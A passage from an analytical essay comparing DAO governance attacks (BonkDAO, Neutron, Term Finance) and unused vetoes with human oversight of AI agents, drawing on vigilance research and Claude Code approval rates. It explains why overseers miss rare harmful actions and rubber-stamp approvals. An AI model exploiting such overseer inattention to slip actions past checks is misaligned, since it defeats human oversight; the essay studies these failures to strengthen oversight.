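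An additional checker may even do nothing. *Games in Public Announcement* (2024) finds an equilibrium in which one of two validators sometimes checks and the other never does. Mamageishvili and Felten get a similar result for a validator who has paid a deposit and an outsider who hasn't but can still challenge claims. The outsider never checks, even if catching a lie would also win the validator's deposit.

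These predictions assume that all players know the stakes and calculate perfectly. With the single validator above, about one claim in 1.1 million would be false, which is too rare for anyone to learn the rate from experience. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model predicts, because some people check claims for altruistic reasons or to protect their reputations.

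The game also applies only if the opponent responds to how often people check. A thief who watches a DAO's turnout does respond, but an AI agent that makes honest mistakes doesn't make more of them when nobody is looking. If its error rate is fixed, the checker's best strategy is to always check when the rate is above C/(R + L) and never check when it is below. So an overseer may sensibly stop checking a reliable agent altogether, and then won't notice if it becomes less reliable.

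### Looking for something rare

Experiments since the 1940s have shown that people who check can miss what is there, contrary to what the economic models assume. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were well trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

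Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a plain white surface, one step per second. Twelve times in every 20 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and the volunteers had to report each skip. Some watched for two hours without a break. According to the National Academies, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly.

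A 30-minute break after the first half hour fully restored performance, and feedback on performance also helped. A telephone message urging people to try harder produced a sharp improvement, but warning them to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the improvement after the call to the interruption itself, and note that Mackworth found no benefit from simply urging people to be attentive.

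The National Academies report that in later experiments people also missed more signals when harmless events came faster, even when the proportion of signals stayed the same. An overseer who has to check hundreds of routine payments may therefore be worse at finding a bad one than someone who checks a few.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell signals from other events, or more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent experiments that point to greater reluctance to report and lapses of attention.

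Mackworth's signals vanished if people missed them, but a proposal or payment request stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical screening, where experts can study each image for as long as they like. They still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the first experiment of this kind, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

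Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on working radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Each image went to one radiologist, and cancers made up about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

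The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew the second was a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought they were examining real patients, which makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation.

Many other experiments have found the same effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average may be too high. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so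 they provide little evidence about attacks that happen once in thousands of actions.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was there. An overseer who sees one payment after another turn out fine gets much the same feedback.

None of these people had to read a contract or judge whether a payment made sense, so their miss rates don't carry over directly to overseers. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cause that would also affect reading. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and concluded that only more time and attention may reduce such errors.

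### What pay and duty can fix

Paying people to vote is a straightforward way to reduce abstention, but it gives them no added reason to read the proposals. If a DAO pays $25 for each vote, the holder with $2,000 of tokens can justify spending $20 worth of time on voting even with no chance of deciding the result. The holder gets the same $25 without reading the proposal, and reading it helps only if it changes the vote and the vote changes the result. A sense of duty has the same weakness if people feel obliged to vote but not to inform themselves.

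Pay works better in the volunteer's dilemma, where the useful act is visible. If everyone who raises a valid alarm receives at least c, nobody gains by waiting. A strong enough sense of duty has the same effect.

Bounties for catching cheats are less effective against a strategic opponent, because they are worth little to checkers when cheating is rare. Paying for every check isn't enough either if the checker only has to report a verdict. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that when verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no reward scheme has an equilibrium in which the person doing the work and the verifiers are all certain to be honest. If the work is always sound, a verifier can save effort by reporting success without looking. An overseer can likewise click "approve" on an AI agent's plan without reading it.

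Mamageishvili and Felten's solution is to pay for proof of attention. In randomly chosen rounds, a validator has to post a response, but only someone who has calculated the correct result can tell which rounds these are. If P is the chance of such a test, p the payment for a correct response, c the cost of posting it and L the deposit lost for failing to respond, checking pays when

P > C/(p − c + L)

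If checking costs $1, a correct response earns $50 after costs and a missed one loses $50, then testing just over 1% of rounds is enough to make validators check every time. Testing just over 2% would also cover the cost of their work, ignoring what their deposits could have earned elsewhere. However, this method relies on each calculation having one right answer. A trustee could prove in this way that they had opened an invoice, but not that they had thought about whether the charity should pay it.

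Pay and duty have less effect on how often people miss rare things. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewarding correct answers and penalizing misses reduced the problem. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets also improved detection, but how often a target appeared mattered more. The hospital radiologists had a professional duty to find cancers and still missed 30% of them.

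Kunar and colleagues tested other kinds of motivation on people with no medical training, in mammogram experiments where 4% of the images showed a cancer. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers. So did falsely telling people that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. But the people told this also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. An overseer under the same pressure might just block more harmless payments.

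Changing the task has had mixed results too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues, however, count double reading, in which two people screen each image, among the methods that have worked. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted test cases was no more sensitive than double reading.

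In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success with planted tests. They added images that always contained a target to a search for rare letters, and told people afterwards where the target was. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Airports use a similar system that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

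But in another of their experiments, where people searched for both a T and an O, planting only one letter didn't help them find the other. Eye tracking in a later version showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, rather than searching more thoroughly. The real targets in these experiments appeared at random, but an attacker who knew what the tests looked like could choose an attack that looked different.

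## What it costs to take over a vote that few attend

When most members stay away, an attacker can buy enough votes to outnumber those who remain. A harmful proposal has to reach quorum and beat the opposition, so the attacker needs whichever number of votes is larger. If Q is the quorum, O the votes that opponents will probably cast and P the price of a token, then

cost ≈ max(Q, O) × P

The attack pays if

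max(Q, O) × P < A × (1 − s)

Here A is the value of the assets the vote controls, and s is the chance that someone stops the theft by means other than outvoting the attacker.

Suppose the solar-farm DAO's tokens trade at $2 and its treasury holds $3 million. Its quorum is 400,000 votes, or 4% of the 10 million tokens. An attacker who expects a one-in-four chance of being stopped would value an attempt to take the treasury at $2.25 million.

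At 4% turnout, at most 400,000 votes can oppose the proposal. The attacker needs just over 400,000 tokens, which cost about $800,000, and can expect to make about $1.45 million. At 40% turnout, the opposition could reach 4 million votes, and beating it would cost more than $8 million, nearly three times what the treasury holds. The attacker would also have to buy tokens from the opponents, because only 6 million are in circulation.

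Turnout protects the treasury only if voters read the proposal. On Snapshot, voters on average cast about 80% of the voting power in favor. If 40% turn out and vote the same way, the proposal gets 3.2 million votes for and 800,000 against, and the attacker needs no tokens. The 2023 attack on Tornado Cash worked roughly like this. Members approved the disguised proposal, and the attacker sold the tokens gained from it for about $1 million, according to *Common Vulnerabilities*, an article by Dotcom for the security firm Sigma Prime.

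The inequality also implies that the attack is unprofitable only when s exceeds 1 − cost/A, which is 73% for the solar farm at 4% turnout. If tokens are very cheap compared with the assets, even a veto that nearly always works won't deter an attacker.

The chance of being stopped, s, also matters for attacks on AI agents, but token prices have no equivalent there because an agent's overseers don't hold votes that anyone can buy on an exchange. Someone trying to steal money through an agent would weigh the expected gain, A × (1 − s), against the cost of deceiving the agent or its overseers. When the overseers stop looking, s falls and the expected gain rises.

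### Buying and reselling votes

An attacker ends up spending less than the purchase price of the tokens, because they can resell them. If the solar farm's token lost 20% of its value after the theft, the attacker would get back $640,000, and the votes would have cost $160,000.

Buying tokens in bulk, however, pushes up their price, which makes a takeover more expensive. In Han and colleagues' model, thin trading therefore protects small holders. The protection weakens as ownership becomes more concentrated, because a large holder needs to buy fewer votes to gain control. The most dangerous holder has a medium-sized share, large enough to make control cheap but too small to lose much from damaging the DAO. Requiring voters to lock up their tokens raises an attacker's costs without making ordinary trading harder.

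Han and colleagues found support for this in data on 570 DAOs, but they measured how fast deposits grew, not how often attacks happened. Thin trading also offers little protection when the token is nearly worthless.

A treasury can even be worth more than all the votes that control it. In November 2019, Digix, a project that issued gold-backed tokens, held about $69 million of ether, while its governance tokens were worth about $29 million in total. According to Dotcom, traders noticed the gap and pushed for the DAO to dissolve, and it wound down in 2020. Nothing was stolen in this case, but the same kind of gap also attracts thieves.

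### Seven attempts

The delay in this table is the time between the end of the vote and the execution of the proposal.

| Case | Cost of the votes | Assets within reach | Loss | Delay | Who noticed, and what stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Cost of a loan lasting one transaction | At least $77 million | $77 million (attacker's profit) | None | The proposal was public for about a day, but nobody stopped it |
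| Swerve, March 2023 | Unknown, for about 450,000 tokens | $1.3 million | None | Never reached | The quorum stopped it |
| Compound Proposal 289, 2024 | Unknown | 499,000 COMP tokens | None | Timelock | Other members noticed and struck a bargain |
| Token of Power, June 2026 | Part of 662 ether | At least $1.58 million | $1.58 million | None | Nobody had time to act |
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | $4.4 million | $21.2 million | $21.2 million | None | Nobody raised an effective alarm in six days |
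| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | $9.4 million | $1.8 million | Minutes at most | Operators halted two blockchains after the theft |
| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | Unknown | About $1 million | About $1 million | Unknown | A researcher described it afterwards |

### No delay after the vote

At Beanstalk, emergency votes took effect immediately. The attacker got the votes with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid in a single transaction, and so paid only the cost of borrowing. The proposal had been public for about a day, so someone who read it could have warned others, but once the attacker voted, nobody had time to react.

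Four years later, Token of Power also had no delay, and its members got less than a day's notice. TRM Labs, a firm that traces blockchain payments, found that the attacker proposed, approved and carried out the takeover within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time, according to the crypto news site Bitcoinist. The attacker had 662 ether available and spent only part of it on the votes, then created new tokens and exchanged them for about $1.58 million.

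BonkDAO, which manages a treasury for the cryptocurrency BONK, gave its members much longer to object. They had six days to vote on a proposal submitted on 30 June 2026 as a plan to rebuild the DAO. The proposal's actions included transferring 4.43 trillion BONK to an account the proposer controlled.

The fullest account is from the security firm QuillAudits, whose *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that the quorum was 1% of the token supply, or about 880 billion votes. On 4 and 5 July, a separate wallet bought and borrowed slightly more than that, at a cost of about $4.4 million. The final count was 882.4 billion votes for and 0.7 billion against. The DAO had set its delay to zero, so the money left as soon as the vote closed.

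The news site Unlock Blockchain counted seven wallets that voted and more than 18,000 eligible members who didn't. QuillAudits puts turnout at 2.9% but doesn't say what that is a percentage of. The votes cast were about 1.0% of the token supply.

The transfer was in the proposal's public list of actions from the first day. Another security firm, Halborn, calls it a hidden clause, but it was hidden only from people who read just the pitch. The veto failed at the step after publication, where someone has to look at the proposal.

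However, the members who stayed away may have had reason not to worry. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account of the attack, says the buyer's votes arrived on the last day. Until then, the proposal was far short of quorum, and a member who checked on 5 July would have seen it on course to fail. A day later, opponents would have had only hours to gather the other 882 billion votes, worth over $4 million, that they needed to defeat it.

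*Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* (Antipov, 2026) reports that BonkDAO confirmed attackers had bought votes in advance and taken about $20 million. The DAO did not say how much the votes cost, so the $4.4 million figure comes from the security firms' analysis of the purchases.

The net cost was probably far lower than $4.4 million. BONK had fallen about 7% by that evening, so an attacker who sold the whole position at that price would have lost about $300,000. Rekt reports that the voting wallet started selling about an hour after the theft. Even at a cost of $4.4 million, the attack would have been profitable on average unless the chance of being stopped was above 79%.

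QuillAudits recommends delaying any treasury transfer by 24 to 72 hours and requiring a second approval from a separate group for large ones. But a delay can also do harm. Compound's timelock held up the repair of its faulty 2021 upgrade while, according to Dotcom, the contract released about $147 million of tokens in total.

A delay also gives no protection unless someone acts during it. Depositors in the lending service Term Finance had a veto, but none of them used it when the service was attacked in August 2026. The attacker bought votes for about $951, and the attack led to a loss of roughly $8.5 million, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026).

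### Opposition that came too late or was too small

Some of Compound's members followed Proposal 289, but too few to stop it from passing in 2024. A large voter known as Humpy had spent four months trying to pass proposals before this one succeeded. The proposal would have given Humpy's group, the Golden Boys, 499,000 COMP tokens and made the group Compound's largest delegate. Dotcom reports that about 290,000 addresses held COMP, and only 57 voted.

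A proposer can keep trying until one proposal passes, so opponents have to win every vote. If opponents muster enough votes 80% of the time, a proposer who tries three times has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8³). Opponents may also grow a little more tired of the subject each time they defeat a proposal.

Proposal 289 is a borderline case because it ended in a deal. Compound agreed to share some of its profits with people who staked COMP (locked it up to earn rewards), and the proposal was cancelled before it took effect. The delay between approval and execution gave the two sides time to bargain, but the opponents still had to make a concession.

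Neutron is a blockchain on which other projects run financial applications. Its developers had moved it to long-term maintenance earlier in 2026. In September, an attacker used a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover" to gain control of two of the applications, Astroport and Drop, and made sure that opponents had almost no time to respond. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that the votes cost $20,199 and that the attacker took $4.9 million in assets from Astroport and $4.4 million from Drop.

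Antipov's *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (2026) reports that the proposal looked like an experiment with AI in blockchain governance. The attacker bought and staked the tokens about 11 minutes before the vote closed. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) puts it at 12 minutes and adds that the vote was expedited, with a shortened voting period. Anyone who checked an hour earlier would have seen none of the attacker's votes.

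A DAO can prevent last-minute buying by counting only tokens held at an earlier moment. Dotcom recommends this mainly as a defence against flash loans. Recording balances before the purchases would also have blocked the votes at Neutron and BonkDAO, where the buyers acquired their tokens after the proposals were public.

But even full turnout would not have made Neutron safe. Antipov cites an estimate by the security firm GoPlus that all the tokens staked to protect its governance were worth about $113,000, while the vote controlled about $9.4 million. An attacker could therefore have outvoted all the stakers together for a little over 1% of the assets. At the price the attacker actually paid, the attack was worth trying unless the chance of being stopped exceeded 99.8%.

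The money in Astroport and Drop belonged to those applications' users, who didn't necessarily hold any Neutron tokens. The applications had their own multisig, but the chain's governance could overrule it. So the users' money depended on a vote in which they might have had no say, and the people voting had little of their own to lose.

An emergency stop outside the voting system saved most of the money. Neutron's operators paused the chain, which trapped an estimated $5 million. The attacker had already moved some of the rest to Cosmos Hub, a neighbouring blockchain. Its validators, who run the computers that maintain it, halted that chain too. Cosmos Hub stayed offline for 24 hours and 48 minutes, during which no one else could use it either.

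Accounts differ on how much the validators recovered. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, gives about 1.73 million ATOM, the currency of Cosmos Hub. Antipov gives 1,227,121, which agrees with Toon's figure of 1.2 million, worth over $2.2 million. Toon and White agree that the attacker kept about $1.8 million. The response therefore saved about four-fifths of the money, but the attacker still kept nearly 90 times what the votes cost.

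Ethereum's community carried out a larger rescue in 2016, after a thief exploited a bug in an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code locked the stolen money for 28 days, and the community used that time to agree on a new version of the blockchain that undid the theft. Dotcom notes that people have strongly resisted doing this again. A DAO that relies on such a rescue needs the help of outsiders who have no obligation to help and may decide that it would be too disruptive.

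Hifi Finance, a lending service, also seems to have lost a vote to late buying. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) cites a blockchain researcher known as Spreek, who says that four transfers of disguised origin funded a last-minute vote that gave the attacker control of the DAO, and that about $1 million of users' collateral was then moved out. The classification as late buying is provisional because it rests on one researcher's reading of the blockchain.

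### Attempts that failed

Swerve was a stablecoin exchange that its developers had abandoned. Its token holders had taken over because nobody could find its multisig signers. In March 2023, someone tried to use a vote to take about $1.3 million. LancerShield's *Swerve Finance hack* describes how 348,000 tokens fell short of the quorum and a second account added 102,000 more. LancerShield lists the $1.3 million as a loss, but its report describes money at risk and an attempt to pass the proposal.

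The quorum blocked the attempt, and would have done so even if nobody had noticed. Low turnout helped, because there were few careless voters who could have pushed the proposal over the threshold. A quorum requires a minimum level of approval, so low turnout helps the defenders until an attacker can afford to reach that level alone.

A quorum high enough to stop thieves can also stop members from passing their own votes. In October 2026, Abracadabra, a lending project that had once held over $6 billion, needed two votes to approve its own closure. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the project cut its quorum from 3 billion to 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000, before the second vote. The cut made the DAO usable again, but it also made the DAO ten times cheaper to capture, since the old quorum would have cost about $260,000 at the same token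 price.

In other failed attempts, someone outside the ordinary membership noticed in time. The exchange Binance said in August 2026 that its monitoring had flagged a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. Nobody could have warned Token of Power in time, because the proposal and the theft happened in the same block.

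After the BonkDAO theft, Hypernative (2026), which sells blockchain monitoring, wrote that one of its customers had already stopped a nearly identical attack. Both companies have an interest in publicising their successes, but the rescue at Indexed Finance followed the same pattern and involved no vendor.

### Which attacks get recorded

These cases can't show how often such attacks succeed. Successful thefts get reported because they leave a measurable loss, but a harmful proposal that fails for lack of votes may leave only an entry on a voting page. There is also no count of the DAOs that attackers considered and left alone. QuillAudits says more than 800 DAOs use the same voting site as BonkDAO, and one theft among them isn't enough to estimate the risk to the rest.

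To widen the record of attacks, Fritsch, Heimbach and colleagues included theoretical attacks and flaws that auditors found before anyone exploited them. This gives a better picture of how DAOs can fail, but it doesn't make it easier to estimate how often they fail, because it mixes possible attacks with real ones.

*Legitimate Overrides* presents a dataset of 705 exploits between 2016 and 2026, with total losses of $78.8 billion, and 137 documented interventions that prevented $2.5 billion in losses. The ratio of these totals, about 3%, doesn't measure the share of at-risk money that vetoes save, because the exploits aren't limited to hostile votes and a council that quietly cancels a bad proposal may never appear in the data.

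Most of the recent cases involve small or abandoned projects, as expected from the arithmetic. When a project declines, its token can lose nearly all its value while the project still controls other people's deposits, and the members who might have objected drift away. Attackers can look for projects in this state, so the victims aren't a random sample of DAOs with low turnout.

Low turnout alone doesn't make an attack cheap. Few of Uniswap's token holders vote either, but its quorum of 40 million tokens would have cost about $300 million at October 2026 prices, not counting the price rise that buying them would cause. Large services can still be vulnerable, though. Compound was a large and active lending service when 57 addresses decided Proposal 289.

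## A depositor veto that nobody used: Term Finance, August 2026

Term Finance is a lending service that matches borrowers and lenders at fixed interest rates. It also ran vaults, in which professional managers called curators managed depositors' pooled funds. Depositors could block a curator's changes before they took effect, but otherwise didn't have to do anything. An overseer who can veto an AI agent's actions has much the same job.

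The attacker who took about $8.5 million from the vaults in August 2026 did it by gaining control of the depositors' votes.

### How depositors could block a change

The fullest account of the case is *Term Finance Governance Takeover* by Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses. A curator's change waited in a queue for about seven days, during which depositors could vote to cancel it through their vault's own DAO. According to Term's documentation, cited in The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), nobody could execute a change after a successful veto.

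The depositor veto was an objection window. Sawinyh (2026) quotes the standard ballot in *Term Finance*. A yes vote meant a veto, and the change could otherwise go ahead once the vote expired. Sawinyh considers the design reasonable because curators adjust vaults constantly and so few depositors vote that requiring approval would have stalled the vaults.

Depositors received shares in a vault but could vote only after converting them into a separate voting token, and almost nobody did. In the main vault, which held ether, a single account had converted 0.05 of a share, worth about $100. The five vaults that the attacker later emptied of USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar, had no voters.

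Nexus Mutual counts five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026, and nobody voted in any of them. This is limited evidence of neglect, because hardly anyone had a vote to cast. The changes that Sawinyh examined were also housekeeping, such as switching a health check on or off, so a careful depositor may have had nothing to object to.

### Six days in public

Sawinyh and Nexus Mutual reconstruct the attack from blockchain records.

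| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 August, 05:01 | The attacker's first account receives 1 ether through Tornado Cash |
| 17 August, 05:21 | The account deposits 0.5 ether in the main vault |
| 17 August, 05:25 | The attacker opens a proposal in the main vault's DAO |
| 18 August, 03:59 | A second account receives 1 ether through Tornado Cash |
| 21 August | The second account deposits $5 in each of five USDC vaults and opens proposals there |
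| 23 August, 06:25 | Voting closes on the main vault's proposal, and 12 seconds later the attacker executes it |
| 23 August, 06:47 | The attacker executes the five USDC proposals |
| 23 August, 07:59 | The main vault's largest depositor converts 2,837 shares into votes |

The attacker converted the shares from the half-ether deposit into 0.4852 voting tokens, which were 90.66% of the 0.5352 in existence. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, reports that a proposal needed 50% support and 5% participation, and that anyone could open one without holding any votes. The attacker had enough votes to meet both thresholds alone.

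The proposal for the main vault copied the title and text of the curators' routine ballots, including the instruction to vote yes to veto. A yes vote approved whatever actions the proposal contained, which on a genuine ballot meant cancelling a curator's change. The actions in this proposal handed over the vault, so a depositor who followed the instruction would have voted for the theft.

The list of actions was public for six days, and anyone who read it could have found this out. The first three of its 17 entries dealt with removing the seven-day delay, and the address of the contract that would receive the money appeared six times.

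The five USDC proposals were public for two days and were much less disguised. Sawinyh quotes their recorded text, which has three dots for a title and a blank description. Nexus Mutual says that all twelve of the attacker's proposals used the veto wording, but the quoted text is better evidence.

Executing the main proposal set the delay to zero, recalled ether from the four funds the vault had invested in, and sent 2,841.74 ether to the attacker. The USDC vaults lost another $1.68 million. At Sawinyh's ether price for that morning, $2,387, the total loss was $8.46 million. Term later cut the value of a share in the main vault by 97.1%.

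Some of the victims had never chosen to use Term. The curator of Tori Finance, a separate service, had placed part of its deposits in one of the USDC vaults, which lost about $454,000. Sawinyh cites a researcher who said Tori had promised to cover the loss.

For several hours after the theft, a depositor who checked only the share price would have noticed nothing. The vault's accounts recorded the missing ether as a loan to an investment strategy, so each share still appeared to be worth 1.03 ether.

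### The depositors who reacted

The largest depositor held 2,837 shares, worth about $7 million. That was about 99.9% of the main vault, based on the total supply Sawinyh recorded. This depositor had no reason to think one vote wouldn't matter or that somebody else would deal with the problem. If the depositor had converted the shares before 17 August, the attacker's half ether would have bought about 0.02% of the votes.

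Rational abstention and the volunteer's dilemma therefore explain little about the main vault, unless the account itself pooled money from many people. More likely, the depositor didn't know about the proposal or didn't know that the veto required converting shares in advance. Converting them was evidently not too difficult, since the depositor did it about an hour and a half after the theft.

Nexus Mutual reports that other late conversions pushed the attacker below half of the votes in the DAOs of two USDC vaults and saved two smaller ether vaults from being emptied.

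It is unclear how the largest depositor found out, partly because the sources disagree about when Term announced the attack. Sawinyh puts the announcement at 07:32, 27 minutes before the conversion, but Nexus Mutual puts it at 10:32. If Nexus Mutual is right, the depositor must have learned of the theft some other way. According to Rekt's *Term Labs*, the first public alert came from Defimon, a monitoring bot, which identified the two transactions after the money was gone.

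### Where the accounts disagree

Sawinyh, writing within hours of the theft, says the attacker never needed a majority, but later accounts say the attacker had one. They differ because they divide the attacker's 0.4852 tokens by different totals. Sawinyh divides by all 2,838 shares in the main vault and gets 0.017%, while Anmol and Nexus Mutual divide by the 0.5352 tokens that carried votes.

The later figure describes the vote better, because unconverted shares didn't count. Sawinyh's reading is that the proposal passed because nobody objected. If the later accounts are right, a lack of objections wasn't enough, and the proposal passed because the attacker owned nearly all the votes and voted for it. The zero threshold for opening proposals explains how a stranger could make one, which Sawinyh left open.

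Accounts of the delay also conflict. *Governance as an Attack Surface*, by Sentora, a company that runs crypto investment strategies, notes that some reports describe a safeguard that the attacker bypassed, while others describe a delay that expired without objection. The blockchain records show two waiting periods, which resolves most of the conflict. The six-day vote ran in full and in public, but the seven-day delay that should have followed never started because the proposal abolished it.

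Estimates of the attacker's cost range from less than $30 to about $950. Nexus Mutual's "less than $30" covers only the five USDC deposits, which totaled $25. Sentora values the half ether at $951, so the ether and the deposits together come to about $975, not counting transaction fees. *Current price of Ethereum for August 19, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) lists a price of $1,895.85 for 18 August, which fits Sentora's figure. By the morning of the theft, half an ether was worth about $1,190.

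The actual cost was less than $975, because the attacker deposited that half ether into the same vault they later emptied.

Term has explained some of this, but no full post-mortem has appeared. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) summarises the closest thing to one, an update in which Term confirmed that malicious proposals had cut several delays to zero. Term also said that it was working with the police and that its main lending contracts were unharmed. According to The Block's report, last updated on 19 October, Term has not disclosed why the delay and the veto failed.

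### Two powers the veto body didn't need

The depositors' DAOs existed to cancel curators' changes, but they could also order changes of their own. In the main vault, for example, they could add a new investment strategy and move all the money into it, which depositors would never have needed to do just to block a bad curator.

The DAOs could also remove the delay that protected depositors. Sawinyh compares this to having no delay, since any proposal that passes can start by setting the wait to zero. Anmol and Rekt say nobody has explained whether Term intended this. Cancelling a queued change requires some control over the queue, so Term may have granted full control where a narrower permission would have been enough.

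The charity with an AI agent would have the same problem if the accounts trustees use to object to payments could also make payments. Someone who took over the accounts of two inattentive trustees could empty the charity's bank account without deceiving or even contacting the agent.

### Inattention, enrolment and excess power

Depositors didn't use their veto, but inattention was only one cause of what happened. We can compare the importance of the causes by imagining that Term had fixed one problem and left the others alone.

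If every share had carried a vote automatically, this attack would have failed even with nobody watching, because the attacker's 0.017% stake was far below the 5% participation requirement. But a richer attacker could have met the requirement by depositing about 154 ether, or roughly $290,000 at mid-August prices, and would have won if nobody else voted. The attacker would then have recovered the deposit through the theft. Automatic votes would have made the attack harder to finance, but protection against a well-funded attacker would still have depended on the largest depositor voting.

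Closer attention would have helped, but perhaps less than one would expect from the six days. Sawinyh mentions a snapshot, a record of earlier voting power like the one that would have blocked the late buying at Neutron. If Term's DAOs took it when a proposal opened, a depositor who found the proposal on 18 August was already too late to convert shares and vote against it. The snapshot may therefore have excluded the people with the most to lose. This is uncertain, because late conversions saved other vaults and Nexus Mutual doesn't explain how.

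A depositor who found the proposal in time could still have withdrawn money or warned Term. Term revoked the DAOs' powers on the day of the theft, so it had some way to override them. It isn't clear whether Term could have done this as quickly a day earlier, before the attacker removed the main vault's delay.

The DAOs' power to do more than veto mattered most. If they had only been able to cancel curators' changes, an attacker with every vote could have obstructed the curators but couldn't have taken any money, even if no depositor had ever looked at a proposal. Protecting only the delay would have helped less. The theft would have had to wait another week, but the attacker would have controlled the body meant to cancel it, so depositors would have had to notice the pending theft and withdraw.

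Inattention made the attack cheap and let it go uninterrupted, but the unused veto became a way to steal money because of the powers Term gave the DAOs. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether depositors would have stopped a bad curator. No curator is known to have tried anything harmful, and the attacker didn't need a curator's cooperation.

### Narrower vetoes

Other vault services give their overseers less power. IPOR's *Vault governance and depositor led security best practices* describes a design in which a guardian can pause a vault or veto a queued change, but can't invest the money or alter the settings. Exponent, another vault service, lets managers propose changes and depositors vote "Reject" or "OptOut". Neither design depends on high turnout to stop someone from using the veto to get money.

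Some of the proposed fixes to Term's design would have helped less. Sawinyh suggests requiring a minimum stake from anyone who opens a proposal, and a bond that the proposer loses if depositors veto it. A large enough stake would have made entry more expensive, but an attacker with 90% of the votes would have kept the bond. Anmol recommends an automatic list of every setting a proposal would change, shown separately from the proposal's title. The list would have shown the removal of the delay to anyone who looked, and it could also have been used to trigger an alarm.

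Even a narrow veto can do harm if an attacker controls it. Sawinyh points out that shutting down a Term vault counted as a change in settings, so depositors could veto it. An attacker who owned nearly all the votes could have used an ordinary veto to keep a damaged vault open.

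## Whether people who supervise AI agents behave like DAO voters

Term Finance's depositors never had to stop a curator who was trying to do harm, so we can't tell from their record whether they would have. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a more direct test, in which 1,053 people reviewed an AI agent's commands one at a time. One of the commands was clearly dangerous, and only 143 people rejected it.

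The agent was Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until that month, it asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This is an approval requirement with the user as the only overseer. According to Anthropic, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so unlike most token holders, these overseers do take part. Their value as a check depends on whether they look at what they approve.

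### How often users say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Neither explains how the company counted, so the rise may come from a change in method.

A high approval rate doesn't prove neglect, because most of an agent's commands do harmless things, such as listing files or running tests, that a careful reviewer would also approve. The median Compound proposal won 97.7% of the vote, which could likewise reflect either careful agreement or habit.

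Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people approve single commands by reflex. A user may reject a plan only because another approach seems better, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans. But it does suggest that people who approve commands without thinking will still consider a question that comes up less often and affects the result they want.

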